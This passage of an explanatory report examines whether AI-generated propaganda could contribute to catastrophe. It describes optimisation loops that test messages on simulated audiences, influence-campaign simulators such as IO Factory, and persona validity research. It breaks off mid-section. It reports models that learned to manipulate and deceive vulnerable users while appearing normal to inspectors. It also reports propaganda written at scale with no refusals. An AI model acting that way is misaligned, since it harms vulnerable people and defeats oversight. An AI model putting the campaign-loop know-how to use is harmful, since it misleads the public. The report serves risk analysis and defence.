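# AI-generated propaganda as a path to catastrophe

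## What is the worry about AI propaganda, and what counts as a catastrophe?

AI-generated propaganda is political messaging that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces for people who want to sway an audience for their own ends. Governments, parties and armed movements have made propaganda for centuries, but it used to take writers, translators and a lot of time. Language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language, now do much of that work for very little money. Some researchers fear this could help cause wars, mass killings or lasting dictatorships. Others think people are too hard to persuade for that to happen.

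The kind of campaign people worry about might start with an official who wants fewer people in a neighbouring country to support its defence treaty. A language model writes several thousand messages, varying the argument, the tone and the supposed speaker. Other copies of the model simulate the audience. Each copy receives a short description of a person, such as a retired miner who distrusts the capital or a nurse with two sons of military age, and produces that person's probable reaction. Software scores the reactions, drops the weak messages and has the model write variants of the strong ones. After some rounds, the official sends the best messages to real people through fake accounts, hired influencers or advertisements, and uses what those people click, share or answer to guide the next round.

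The last step, learning from live reactions, is the core of what *Puppets or partners?* (2026) calls cyborg propaganda, in which volunteers use their real identities to spread messages that an AI system words differently for each of them. AI monitors could track how the public responds, and organisers could then train the writing system further (fine-tune it) on the narratives that worked.

### What the words mean

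Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience toward the sender's political ends, whether its claims are true or false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same definition. A genuine photograph of a bombed school is propaganda if a ministry circulates it to keep a war popular. Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, even one shared in good faith. It becomes disinformation when the people spreading it know that it is false.

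Propaganda need not be false. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) notes that researchers often treat disinformation as a question of real or fake, whereas propaganda works by picking convenient facts and playing on emotion. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), a study of India and Taiwan, found that Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Fact-checkers have little to correct in such material.

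An influence operation is an organised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour, usually without revealing who runs it. It can be foreign or domestic, and it need not convince anybody. Goldstein and colleagues list persuasion as one aim, along with stirring people who already agree into action and distracting an audience from something awkward. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts, used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. The people who turned up may not have changed their views at all. Persuasion over decades is harder to measure. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had made HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27 per cent of African Americans still believed it. A survey so much later cannot show how many of them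 would have believed it without the Soviet campaign.

### Why the harm is intermediate

In this report, catastrophe means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the lasting loss of a society's self-government. A war between nuclear powers would qualify. Fake accounts that tipped a close election would do serious damage, but that would not be a catastrophe unless the winner went on to abolish elections for good. A riot that killed forty people would not qualify either.

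Propaganda alone rarely comes close to causing a catastrophe. It also needs a grievance to exploit, weapons, soldiers who obey, and a government willing to act. So it often makes more sense to ask whether AI propaganda is a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely without causing one by itself.

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, lists loss of control under malfunctions and deliberate manipulation of the public under malicious use. The imagined treaty campaign is malicious use, because the AI system does what the official asks and the official can still switch it off.

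This is why the harm counts as intermediate. It could far exceed that of an ordinary scam, which mostly stops with its victims, but it does not require an AI system with aims of its own. Training AI systems to follow instructions more faithfully would not remove the danger, because a faithful system is what the operator wants. The severity depends heavily on who gives the orders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, including years of personalised propaganda, autonomous weapon swarms and mass surveillance.

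The risk from AI propaganda overlaps somewhat with the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues include persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, so a society that builds very persuasive AI for its politicians has also built one of those abilities.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than today's chatbots. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss risks from AI, Kokotajlo (2020) speculated about systems that would find the most convincing case for any conclusion and any audience. Kokotajlo expected slow progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in a society's shared ability to work out what is true, not a world driven insane by AI. Kokotajlo thought even a moderate decline deserved attention, because a society that reasons worse handles every other danger worse, and because the decline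 could contribute to world war, revolution or sectarian conflict. The post gave about a 5 per cent chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right goals.

One objection in the discussion that followed was that AI is almost irrelevant, because any new technology changes which ideas spread best. On this view, what matters is whether people's powers of persuasion outpace their other skills. Later contributors discussed AI companions and assistants that might shape a person's views over months.

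Goldstein and colleagues asked how language models would change the actors behind a propaganda campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread. They took this three-part division from a framework by the disinformation researcher Camille François. Their study was a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it built on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021.

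AI changes who can run propaganda campaigns mainly by making text cheaper. This lets in groups that could not previously afford a campaign, and it helps firms that sell propaganda as a service. A student at Harvard Medical School gave a small demonstration in 2019, when the state of Idaho asked for public comments on a change to its Medicaid health programme. The student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people.

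Behaviour changes because an operator can do more with the same staff. Campaigns had long tested content on one platform before moving it to others, and Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make such testing cheaper. They also foresaw chatbots that argue with targets one at a time, and propagandists who fine-tune a model on data about what users engage with. Such fine-tuning is close to the loop in the treaty example, but with real users instead of simulated ones.

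A model can write fluently in a language that a campaign's operator speaks badly. It can also phrase every post differently, which makes campaigns harder to detect because investigators often find them by spotting copied text.

Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to influence operations, but they called the rest of their analysis speculative. They reasoned that an operation needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distributing the output and an audience that the output can affect. They considered effects on people's beliefs, but not whether those effects could lead to catastrophe.

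*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to AI swarms, which are sets of many AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and coordinate toward one goal. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms may run millions of small tests comparing versions of a message, spread the most effective ones at machine speed and repeat the process.

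### How researchers measure persuasion

A message persuades people if it changes what they would otherwise have thought. People who come across a message on their own may already differ from those who don't, so researchers randomly assign some participants to see it and others, the control group, to see something irrelevant. With enough participants, the two groups start out similar on average in age, politics and temperament. If their views later differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

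*persuasive effect = average outcome in the message group − average outcome in the control group*

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people recruited online. It tested arguments for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that US state colleges charge residents. One group watched an unrelated video as a placebo, and another watched a teacher make the case from personal experience. Two more groups exchanged messages with a chatbot, which introduced itself as a human to one group and as an AI to the other. Everyone then rated three immigration policies on five-point scales.

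The chatbot groups finished 0.363 scale points above the placebo group, with a standard error of 0.027 and a plausible range of roughly 0.31 to 0.42. The teacher's video scored 0.349, too close to the chatbots' result to tell them apart. Both effects amount to a rise of about 13 percentage points in support for the tuition policy. Most persuasion experiments stop at the first survey, but this one surveyed 3,412 of the participants again five weeks later, and a little over half of the chatbot's effect remained.

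*When Agents Persuade* cites a 2024 experiment by Goldstein and others in which 43.5 per cent of participants agreed with a thesis after reading propaganda by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, compared with 24.4 per cent in the control group. The effect is 19.1 percentage points, meaning about nineteen more people in every hundred agreed. A headline could accurately call this a 78 per cent increase, which sounds far more alarming. Neither figure measures whether any of those people would vote differently, let alone fight.

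A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive they find a message. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on such ratings when it assessed the risks of its o1 model, arguing that ratings seldom match how persuasive a message actually is. But *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .41 between ratings and attitudes across 40 earlier results, and concluded that ratings are useful for planning campaigns.

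However, the National Communication Association points out that the causation behind that correlation may run the other way. Smokers who already want to quit may praise an anti-smoking advertisement because they agree with it. A correlation across readers also doesn't show which of two messages is more effective. Suppose that readers of message A rate it 8 out of 10 on average and half of them end up in favour, while readers of message B rate it 7 and 55 per cent end up in favour. Within each group, the readers who gave high marks may well be the ones in favour, so the correlation could be strong even though the message with the higher average rating is less effective. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects, the higher-rated message was more effective in only 58 per cent, which is not significantly better than chance.

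In the treaty campaign, if the software asks simulated people how convincing they find each message, it may produce messages that supporters of the official's view enjoy, without changing anyone else's mind. This could happen even if the simulated people were perfect copies of real ones.

### The chain that has to hold

For the whole process to end in catastrophe, five things have to be true.

1. Simulated audiences predict real ones, at least well enough to rank messages.
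2. Selecting and rewriting messages on the strength of those predictions makes them more persuasive than a competent first draft.
3. The messages reach large numbers of real people, who pay attention to them.
4. Those people change their opinions or behaviour, for long enough to matter.
5. The change leads to mass death or the lasting loss of self-government, in spite of whatever rivals, courts, journalists and armies do in the meantime.

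Moderate differences in the probability assigned to each condition lead to very different probabilities for the whole chain. If each of the five conditions had a 50 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be about 33 per cent. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Propaganda's effect on public opinion also depends on its reach multiplied by its persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and most laboratory studies guarantee that participants receive it. If a conversation moves the people who have it by 13 points but only 2 per cent of the public has it, public opinion as a whole moves by about a quarter of a point.

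An operation could skip some steps in this chain, though. If simulated audiences proved useless, an operator could test on real people, as advertisers do, and past propagandists managed without computers or simulations. An operation can also do harm without changing opinions on the issue at hand, because making people suspect that anything they read might be fake can wear down trust. Schroeder and colleagues describe a route of this kind, in which swarms spread doubt about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public will tolerate a postponed election or a rejected result. They present this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast.

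### Sceptics and alarmed researchers

Sceptics doubt that AI propaganda will reach and persuade enough people to cause a catastrophe. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from AI in the 2024 elections did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their summary, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, gives the difficulty of mass persuasion as one reason. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that AI makes it cheaper for bad actors to do things they could already do. *Misinformation reloaded?* likewise finds that fears of more, better and more personalised misinformation are overblown.

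Schroeder and colleagues make the fullest case for alarm. They argue that past campaigns are a poor guide to AI propaganda because people had to run them by hand. AI swarms would operate continuously, adapt as they went, and could create a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. This could work where a single clever argument fails, because people take cues from what others around them seem to believe.

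Sceptics and those who worry about AI propaganda can both cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A sceptic takes this as evidence that people are hard to reach and even harder to persuade. Schroeder and colleagues see it as a result of the limits of human staff, who cost money, post slowly and cannot try many versions of a message. AI would remove those limits, but a thousand times more messages may still achieve very little if the audience was the main obstacle.

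## How can an AI system test propaganda on simulated people?

Researchers have built and published every part of the loop in the treaty example. Most wanted to study the danger or train better sales and conversation software, and few checked their results on real people.

The main reason to simulate an audience is cost. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses a simulated listener because collections of real persuasive conversations are expensive to produce and cover few situations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, cites evidence that language models' judgements of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with people's. If so, a developer can get feedback on a persuasive text as cheaply as they can generate it.

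### One turn of the loop

The operator first builds a simulated audience. Each persona can be anything from five facts (age, sex, education, income, and whether the person lives in a town or the country) to a whole life story. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) describes software that starts from survey data on the values held by different demographic groups. A language model then invents anecdotes to fit those values and summarises them as a biography, which the software gives to the simulated person as memories.

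Next, a language model writes the candidate messages. If it writes 1,000 about the treaty and 20 simulated people respond to each one, the test takes 20,000 short responses. The software can ask each simulated person to choose between two messages, rate a message out of ten or write a comment. It can also ask about the treaty itself, which comes closer to measuring persuasion. Simulation has an advantage here because the operator can run the same retired miner twice, once with the message and once with an irrelevant text, whereas a researcher working with real people needs two similar groups.

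The reactions are scored to rank the messages, but a small panel will produce a noisy ranking. If all 1,000 messages were equally good, and each simulated person had an even chance of liking any of them, about one message would get 17 or more of the 20 votes by luck. The operator can catch most of these flukes by showing the top-ranked messages to a new panel.

After the operator releases the best messages, real people's reactions can guide the next batch, as in the treaty example. The operator can also use those reactions to correct the simulated audience where its predictions were wrong.

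### Choosing a message or training the writer

An operator can use the scores only to pick messages. The model that wrote the messages doesn't change, so a new campaign about grain exports would have to start again with another thousand drafts. Alternatively, the operator can train the writing model on the scores. If the training works, the model's first draft on grain exports should be closer to what the audience likes.

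Picking messages works with any model the operator can get text from. Training requires either a copy of the model or the help of the company that runs it, and the company may refuse. El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged their election task as unsafe and rejected it, though it accepted their sales and social media tasks. They could still train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on election material, because anyone can download these smaller models.

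In the election task, the model received the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and wrote two short campaign statements. Its instructions were to make them as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, read both statements, wrote down their thoughts and chose a candidate. El and Zou repeated this for 1,024 candidates and kept another 1,024 for testing. In two similar tasks, the models wrote sales pitches for electronics and social media posts about news articles.

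The simulated voters did not resemble a real electorate. Their personas came from a collection of character biographies, and the two examples El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two ways of training the writer. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the statement that most of the simulated voters preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to make the winner more probable. The training minimises this quantity, known as a loss:

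L(RFT) = −E[log π(w | a)]

Here *a* is the candidate's biography, and *w* is the winning statement together with the reasoning the model wrote before it. π(w | a) is the probability that the model would produce *w* when given *a*, and E means the average over all the examples. The logarithm penalises low probabilities heavily, so a word given a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one given 0.5 adds about 0.7. The margin of victory has no effect, so a statement that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that won by 20 to 0.

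Text feedback, which El and Zou introduced, adds a second exercise. The model must also predict what each simulated voter wrote about the two statements:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The two statements are m₁ and m₂, and tᵢ is the written reaction of voter number *i*. Σ sums over all 20 voters, and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight given to the second exercise. A vote shows only which statement won, but a written reaction may show, for example, that the line about taxes worked and the closing slogan didn't. El and Zou hoped that a model able to predict these reactions would also write better statements.

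### What the training changed

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version before the simulated audience. An untrained model would win half of the contests against itself, so they report the gain over 50 per cent. Llama trained with text feedback won 54.87 per cent of the election contests, a gain of 4.87 percentage points.

They also had another OpenAI model, gpt-4o, look for harmful content. In one check, labelled disinformation, it judged whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source text. The table gives the gain and the result of that check for the same model and training method.

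| Task | Model and method | Gain over an even split (points) | Messages with unsupported figures, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
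| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | −14.7% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different runs. The gain in vote share came from Llama with text feedback, while both increases came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

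The relative changes also sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Llama's 26.2 per cent increase in the election task amounts to about 13 more flagged statements in every thousand. Even that figure is uncertain, because gpt-4o's verdicts on the same statements varied. In three passes over the statements Llama wrote after text feedback, gpt-4o flagged 6.84, 6.93 and 5.47 per cent. The last figure is lower than the 5.66 per cent it flagged in one pass over the untrained model's statements.

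This check doesn't reliably detect disinformation, because it would flag a true statistic that the model remembered from its training data and miss a lie that contained no numbers. El and Zou quote one social media post that says a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta killed 80 people, when the source article said at least 78. The populism check was also crude, since it looked for charged phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". By that measure, the share of populist statements rose from 23.02 to 24.97 per cent for Llama with text feedback.

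Llama's social media posts were an exception to the general pattern. Training made them more popular with the simulated audience, yet fewer of them contained unsupported figures, so training for approval doesn't always lead a model to make things up. Llama started with far more unsupported figures than Qwen, but after text feedback the two models were less than a point apart. This audience may have led both toward a similar style.

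El and Zou repeated the work with a second simulated audience, whose personas consisted only of randomly chosen demographic facts. The gains were mostly larger, for example 7.10 points for Llama with text feedback in the election task. Populist language increased again, by an average of 19.3 per cent, but the frequency of unsupported figures in election statements did not change on average. There is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of training produces populist language than that it produces false claims. An operator who wanted true but one-sided propaganda would still have to check the winning messages for accuracy, because the models were sometimes unfaithful to their sources despite clear instructions.

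El and Zou measured which of two messages a simulated voter preferred. They had no control group and did not ask what the voter thought beforehand, so none of these gains measures persuasion. A gain of 4.87 points over an earlier version of the same model does not mean that a candidate would gain 4.87 points in an election.

El and Zou checked one result on real people. After they removed participants who failed attention tests, 38 people compared product descriptions in 49 scenarios. These people preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its 55.93 per cent in simulation. El and Zou calculate that chance would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand times. That calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is greater. The check covered only sales,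 and participants didn't buy anything; they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The result is a reason to take simulated audiences seriously for advertising, but it is little evidence of whether the same training would work on opinions about a defence treaty.

### Learning to persuade, or learning to please a simulation

A model that trains against a simulated audience may learn only what appeals to that audience. El and Zou acknowledge this possibility, since a language model may favour text that resembles its own. If gpt-4o-mini tends to favour a certain turn of phrase, twenty personas played by it will probably favour it too.

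One way to test whether a model has learned only the quirks of its simulated audience is to change the audience after training. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small Llama model that trained by trying to persuade a single larger one. It became more persuasive, and much of the improvement carried over to models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen, so it had learned something more general than its training partner's quirks. It was still less persuasive than the leading models of the time. However, all of these audiences were language models, which learn from much the same text and may share quirks that people lack.

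An AI system can also train by holding conversations. The system in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* talks to a simulated person whose attitude changes as they talk. A separate network uses predicted rewards to learn which persuasive strategy to try next. This method falls somewhere between picking messages and training the writer, because the network learns to choose a strategy and the language model writes the words.

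In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) rewarded models for positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Without being told to, the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A propagandist who trained a chatbot on approval might therefore get one that manipulates only lonely or frightened people, and an inspector who tested it as an ordinary user would probably see nothing wrong.

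### Simulating a whole platform

El and Zou's voters each read political messages alone, two at a time. People usually see such messages among other posts, notice who has shared them, and argue about them, so several research groups have put simulated people on simulated social networks.

Puelma Touzel and colleagues invented a town called Storhampton, gave its inhabitants accounts on a private server running Mastodon, an open-source social network, and held an election for mayor. The candidates were Bill, who wanted tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley, who wanted more environmental protection. The software polled every inhabitant every half hour of a simulated day. In one version, the researchers gave one inhabitant, Glenn, the goal of winning votes for Bill by spreading disinformation and using other underhand methods.

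With 20 inhabitants, Bradley's early lead shrank quickly when Glenn was manipulating them. With 100, Glenn made little difference. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the number of manipulators may have to grow with the population. But they report only one run for each version and size, and Bradley's lead also disappeared in the control version, which had no manipulator. Opinions in a simulated town can shift on their own, so a campaign's effect is hard to see without a good comparison.

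*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) ran 11 simulated elections, each with 16 voters and two candidates. A separate language model labelled the messages and found examples of nearly all of the 25 persuasion techniques on its list, most often appeals to credibility, emotion and logic. Yet the voters' assigned political views and personality traits had little clear connection with how they voted. In some runs the voters became obsessed with ink and collectively demanded written proof of everything. An operator who relied on this electorate might have mistaken such quirks for the concerns of real voters.

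In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied the campaigners instead of the voters. The team, from the University of Southern California and two other universities, simulated 50 users of a network resembling X. Ten of them aimed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election, and half of them already leaned toward the campaign's view.

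The researchers tried three arrangements, with three 50-step runs of each. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met privately every five steps to review how their posts had performed, and each proposed tactics for the next period. Another AI agent then combined the proposals into a ranked list of five strategies. The third arrangement follows the loop of deploying, measuring and repeating, with simulated users in place of the public.

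Of the posts that campaigners shared, 82 per cent came from fellow campaigners in the first arrangement, 96 per cent in the second and 94 per cent in the third. Knowing who was on the team was therefore almost as useful for coordination as holding meetings. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also contained explicit instructions for coordination. The campaigners may therefore have been partly following instructions, although Orlando and colleagues describe the coordination as emerging without explicit guidelines.

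The reviews seemed to help the campaign spread. Ordinary users shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first arrangement, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third. But the audience did not become more diverse, and users who already agreed picked up the hashtag much faster than those who didn't. The study did not measure persuasion. Orlando and colleagues note that a user may adopt a hashtag without endorsing the campaign.

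### IO Factory and its persuasion rule

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these simulators, which was built for research and for rehearsing defences. "IO" stands for information operations. The simulator contains simulated civilians, operators who run the campaign's accounts, and a manager program that guides the operators but doesn't post anything itself.

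A campaign in IO Factory has ten phases. In reconnaissance, the operators analyse the population, and in narrative design they and the manager prepare storylines. The operators then establish a presence on the platform (infrastructure) and publish the first campaign posts (content production). In laundering, they relay existing material, which can make its origin less obvious. They bring it into ordinary conversations during integration and circulate it widely during amplification. During absorption, they step back while civilians continue to come across the posts. In adaptation, the manager reviews progress and may send the campaign back to an earlier phase. The run ends with evaluation.

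Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for every attitude that the campaign targets, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian comes across a post, a language model judges whether it is relevant, which way it points and how persuasive it is. A fixed formula then gives the change in the civilian's score:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The judge supplies the post's persuasiveness *p*, the direction *d* in which it pushes, and the judge's confidence γ in that reading. The civilian's trust in the source is τ, and *u* is a weight specific to that civilian. The update rate λ determines how quickly this attitude can change. The repetition weight *r* falls each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. The software adds Δ to the old score and keeps the result between 0 and 10.

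Suppose a civilian's trust in public institutions is 6, and a post accuses the courts of corruption. For illustration, let p = 0.6, τ = 0.5, u = 1, r = 1, λ = 0.1, d = −1 and γ = 0.8. Multiplying these gives −0.024, so the civilian's trust falls to 5.976. If r drops to 0.5 when the civilian sees the post again, trust falls by another 0.012.

The formula determines much of what happens in the simulation. With λ at 0.2, the same post would do twice the damage, and with λ at 0 no campaign could change anyone's mind, however well it was written. As long as the weights are not negative, a civilian who distrusts the source moves less than others but never in the opposite direction. Olejnik and colleagues chose this rule with research on persuasion in mind, and they state it openly so that others can vary it. But running the simulator cannot test the rule, because the simulator assumes it.

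Each run with a campaign is paired with a baseline run that has the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. This separates the campaign's effect from the kind of drift that was a problem in Storhampton. The effect, called directional lift, is the change in the average score with the campaign minus the change without it, counted as positive when it is in the campaign's intended direction. If a campaign aimed to lower trust, and trust fell by 0.40 with the campaign and by 0.10 without it, the lift would be 0.30.

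Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the runs with a campaign also had 1,000 operators. One campaign aimed to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and produced lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. The other aimed to reduce trust in public institutions and produced a lift of 0.336. All three lifts were statistically significant, and they amount to between 1.3 and 3.4 per cent of the 0-to-10 scale.

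With the illustrative values above, 14 different posts would be enough to move a civilian by 0.336. Civilians in the public-institutions campaign each had about 60 measured encounters with posts, and 90.4 per cent of those encounters changed a score, compared with only about a third in the other campaign. The two campaigns also differed in their content and in how many attitudes they targeted, so the bigger shift doesn't show that trust in institutions is especially fragile.

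Statistical significance here means that adding operators reliably changes the simulator's numbers. Olejnik and colleagues say repeatedly that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation also had a very high proportion of operators, one for every ten civilians, which would mean five million accounts in a country of 50 million.

A simulator like this would help a propagandist rank messages less than its size suggests. It can model how posts spread and who sees them, but it relies on a language model to judge how persuasive each post is. If that judgement is poor, simulating 100,000 people, as Olejnik and colleagues did in their largest run, will not improve it.

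### Who could run the loop

Little of this requires a large budget. El and Zou trained a model for one task in one or two hours on a single data-centre chip, and all the experiments they report took about 75 hours. Simulating a day in Storhampton with 20 inhabitants cost Puelma Touzel and colleagues about $10.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether propaganda could be written and graded entirely on consumer hardware, where no AI company could watch or interrupt. He used four small models, one of which comes with Google's Chrome browser. His eight personas described the supposed speakers rather than the audience. They ranged from far left to far right, and each had a tone such as sarcastic or motivational. The models answered 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and produced 11,520 replies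 with no refusals.

One of the four models also judged the replies. The median score it gave each model for staying in character was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. When the far-left and far-right personas had to answer a counter-argument, the judge classed 69 to 85 per cent of their replies as extreme, compared with 42 to 64 per cent without one.

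Olejnik distinguishes manual use, in which people direct all the writing, from semi-automated use, in which they set the strategy and review the output. In a fully automated system, software would write, respond and adapt in a continuous loop. He concludes that such a system is already technically feasible on local machines. His experiment supports this in part, by suggesting that models can write in a steady voice and that grading can be automated. But no human rated the replies, and he did not measure whether they persuaded anyone, so a model that stays in character as a sarcastic nationalist may still be a poor advocate for nationalism.

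US Special Operations Command, whose work includes influencing foreign audiences, would like AI systems that can write propaganda and "test operational campaigns against agent-based replicas of individuals and groups", according to a wish list obtained by The Intercept (2025). It also wants models of entire societies on which its planners could try out different scenarios. A spokesperson told The Intercept that Defense Department rules require human oversight of all such systems, and that the Command's online influence operations do not target the American public.

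## Do simulated people react as real people do?

Simulated people resemble real ones in some ways and not in others, and much of the disagreement about them comes from mixing up four tests. In the treaty campaign, a test of averages checks whether about 55 per cent of the simulated public supports the defence treaty when 55 per cent of the real neighbouring country does. A test of individuals checks whether the real retired miner fills in a questionnaire the way his simulated copy does. A test of treatment effects checks whether a message that raises real support by two points also raises simulated support by two. A test of ranking checks only whether the messages that score best in simulation also work best on real people.

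The official needs the simulated public to rank messages correctly, and success on the other tests doesn't guarantee that. If real support averaged 55 per cent, a simulated public that showed 55 per cent support for every message would match the average and be useless for choosing between messages. But one that doubled the effect of every message would still rank them correctly, even though it got all the effects wrong.

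### Averages, spread and individuals

Early optimism about simulated people came mostly from comparisons of averages. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues gave a language model the backstories of American voters and had it answer questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, count this among the studies in which models reproduced the distribution of real answers. In a newer example, reported in TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each item of two personality questionnaires before 600 people filled them in. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions drawn from a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for those from an astrology textbook.

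A simulated sample can match the average of real people's answers and still have far too narrow a spread, because the models give too few extreme answers. Bisbee and colleagues showed this in 2024, and Kutzner and colleagues call it the most consistent failure of simulated samples. It matters less for a campaign to raise support for a treaty, which depends on the middle of the distribution, than for one to recruit people for violence. Recruitment depends on the few people at the far end, and such a simulation would mostly leave them out.

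Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. The simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real ones, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Most people form their opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged tend to follow a party line on every issue, so the simulated respondents resembled the politically engaged more than the general public. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made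 its answers more uniform.

As a result, the official might give up on people who are open to persuasion. A real opposition voter might dislike the government's taxes but be undecided about the treaty, while the simulated one rejects both.

The best-known evidence on individuals comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to build a simulated copy of every participant. The copies then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with what news reports often call 85 per cent accuracy. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this is a share of people's own consistency:

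*normalised accuracy = how often the copy matches the person's answers ÷ how often the person matches their own answers two weeks later*

If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers after two weeks, a copy that scores 85 per cent matches 68 per cent of the person's answers (0.85 × 80). Dividing the copy's raw agreement by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody can predict answers that a person gives almost at random, but it makes the raw agreement sound higher than it is.

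Copies based only on a person's demographic facts scored about 70 per cent on the same measure, so the two-hour interview added about 15 points. A propagandist can't interview a foreign population for two hours per person, and the personas in most of the systems described so far are more like the demographic copies. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which even copies with plenty of information, or "digital twins", did not replicate the views of the people they represented.

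None of this work measured whether the copies change their minds when the originals do.

### Predicting what a message does

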